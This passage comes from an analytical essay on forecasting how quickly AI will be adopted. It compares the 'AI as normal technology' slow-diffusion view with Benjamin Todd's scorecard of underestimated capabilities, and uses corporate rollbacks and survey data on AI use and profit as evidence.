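Rollbacks can correct particular rows of such a table. When Amazon began requiring two reviews for changes to critical retail systems, it showed that one reviewer was not enough for that kind of work, so the forecast should include the cost of checking. A published error rate helps establish the success rate a job requires. A rollback reported without figures affects only the last row.

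The likelihood ratios can also be converted into months of expected lag. If a forecaster gives even chances to a one-year lag, in which the gap closes quickly, and a three-year lag, in which it lasts, the average is two years. A headline reversal raises the probability that the gap lasts to 56%, which adds six weeks to the average. A measured failure rate adds seven months.

A lag estimated from one firm's results can be badly wrong. McDonald's reported about 85% accuracy in 2021 and about 90% in 2026. If its error rate kept falling by a third every five years, getting from 90% to 95% would take more than eight years. But McDonald's changed its system only once in that period, so the slow improvement mostly reflects how long it took to replace an old supplier.

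### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that the adoption lag will be long. Both also worked on the reliability study of 15 models. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind.

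Narayanan and Kapoor set out the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the economy enormously but slowly. They separate the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and from adoption, the decision to use a product. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis by Second Thoughts, describes their last stage, diffusion, in which organisations change their processes, laws and norms to suit the technology. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

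Rollbacks fit this account well. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford each adopted a system before they had worked out how staff and software should share the work. But a reversal that fits the theory may fit competing theories almost as well, and Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against this kind of support. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they suggest that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. They argue that institutions change slowly even when models improve quickly, so their view does not depend on any particular model being disappointing.

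In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan accept that automation is sometimes good but call some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds.

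The theory's main weakness for a forecaster is that it is hard to test soon. Most of what could happen in three years would be consistent with its claim about decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not put probabilities on that claim. They have also argued that the social effects of AI are hard to predict even three to five years ahead, which is a reason to give wide ranges for any forecast of AI use.

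### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

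| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
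| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasting errors in mathematics were even larger. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

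Todd attributes his early errors partly to hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, estimates that the best models have improved about 1.95 times as fast since around March 2024 as before. Its scores come from test settings that often differ from real products, so they too are evidence about ability, not use.

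He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A system that handles only 2% of a firm's cases may be closer to handling 20% than it looks.

Todd's capability forecasts would have been worse if he had lowered them because of rollbacks. Klarna announced its change of course in May 2025, and Todd joined the forecasting panel for which he made the FrontierMath prediction that August. Klarna's experience with customer chats had no bearing on whether models would learn to solve hard maths problems. If Todd had lowered his 32% forecast to 25% because of Klarna, he would have been 69 points below the September score instead of 62.

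The scorecard does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because most of the large misses concerned benchmarks and mathematics, where their theory allows fast progress. Two of its rows count somewhat against them, since the share of tasks done with AI and the revenue of the leading AI companies both grew faster than most forecasters expected. But Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

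The two sides agree fairly closely about the present but disagree about how long the adoption lag will last. Todd's evidence shows that early signs of use can grow quickly, but it covers only 18 months, which is too short to show how long firms will take to reorganise their work.

### Revenue, profit and use at work

Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, the largest AI company was earning only $38 billion a year at that point. Customers' spending on AI evidently grew faster than even some very bullish writers expected.

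Many of those customers do not report higher profits. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey. About 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, roughly the same share as the year before. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant, and that share was also flat. Meanwhile, the share of organisations scaling AI rose from 38% to 44%, and 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive.

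AI companies' revenue can rise while AI's effect on their customers' profits stays flat. A firm that spends $1 million on AI and saves $1 million by using it adds to AI companies' revenue but not to its own profit. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The 37% figure also counts firms regardless of the size of the effect, so it would not change if a firm's gain rose from 1% of profit to 4%.

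AI use is also very uneven. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, analysed a survey of 38,375 American adults from the summer of 2026. In it, 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, and the 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. AI companies can earn a great deal from a small group of heavy users while AI has little noticeable effect on the typical firm.

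The polling firm Gallup tracks how many Americans use AI in their jobs. The first column of figures comes from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and the second from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |

Ford's and Starbucks's reversals made the news during those 12 months, and daily use still rose by more than half. How soon half of employees will use AI daily depends on how a forecaster extrapolates from two data points. Adding six percentage points a year gives 2032, while multiplying by 1.6 each year gives early 2029.

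Frequent use of AI has not yet changed most jobs much. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup in May 2026 that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this in the early stages, though Todd would too.

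Forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too low, but forecasts of the job cuts it would cause have been too high. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction over the following year. If the ratio of reported to expected reductions stays the same, about 17% will report one in 2027. These figures are managers' impressions, but they suggest that a forecaster should raise most estimates of what AI will be able to do and lower managers' estimates of how soon it will replace their staff.

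### Evidence that should count for more than a headline

A failed second attempt is much stronger evidence than a first reversal. A firm that tries again has usually learned from its mistakes, has better data and can choose a newer model, so its failure is harder to explain away. Suppose a second withdrawal because of errors is 45% likely if the gap lasts for years and 15% likely if it closes within a year. A forecaster who gave the gap a 50% chance of lasting for years would then move to 75% after such a withdrawal, or to 39% if the second attempt succeeded.

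Several other observations would also deserve a larger adjustment than a headline, in one direction or the other.

- A firm publishes error rates for a named, current model and for its staff on the same cases. None of the well-known rollbacks came with such a comparison.
- The share of work that a system handles stays flat through several model upgrades. Klarna's assistant was still handling two thirds of inquiries 15 months after its launch, although Klarna did not say how often it had changed the model. The same result over a further two or three model generations would suggest that the remaining third is hard for a reason that better models do not remove.
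- Unrelated firms with different suppliers fail on the same kind of case, such as customers with several problems at once. This would point to a shared weakness in the models, whereas one firm's failure may come from its own data or planning.
- The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers grows in a repeat of METR's study with 2026 models. A growing gap would lengthen every date in the table for bug fixes, and a gap of only a few points would bring them forward by about a year.
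- Firms remove human checks and their error rates do not rise. If Amazon dropped its extra reviews for critical systems and published a steady number of outages, this would be better evidence of reliability than any benchmark score.
- Customers who bought AI systems two years ago are still using them at the same scale or a larger one. Total revenue cannot show this, because new customers can hide the loss of old ones.
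- McKinsey's 37% starts to rise, or the 6% with large gains does. Either would mean that individual productivity is finally reaching company accounts.

McDonald's may soon provide more evidence with ArchIQ, its new drive-through ordering system. If the company withdraws it because of wrong orders, a forecaster should push back the predicted date for automated ordering much further than after the 2024 withdrawal. If it spreads to thousands of restaurants and staff rarely have to step in, the 2024 withdrawal was mostly a delay of about two years.
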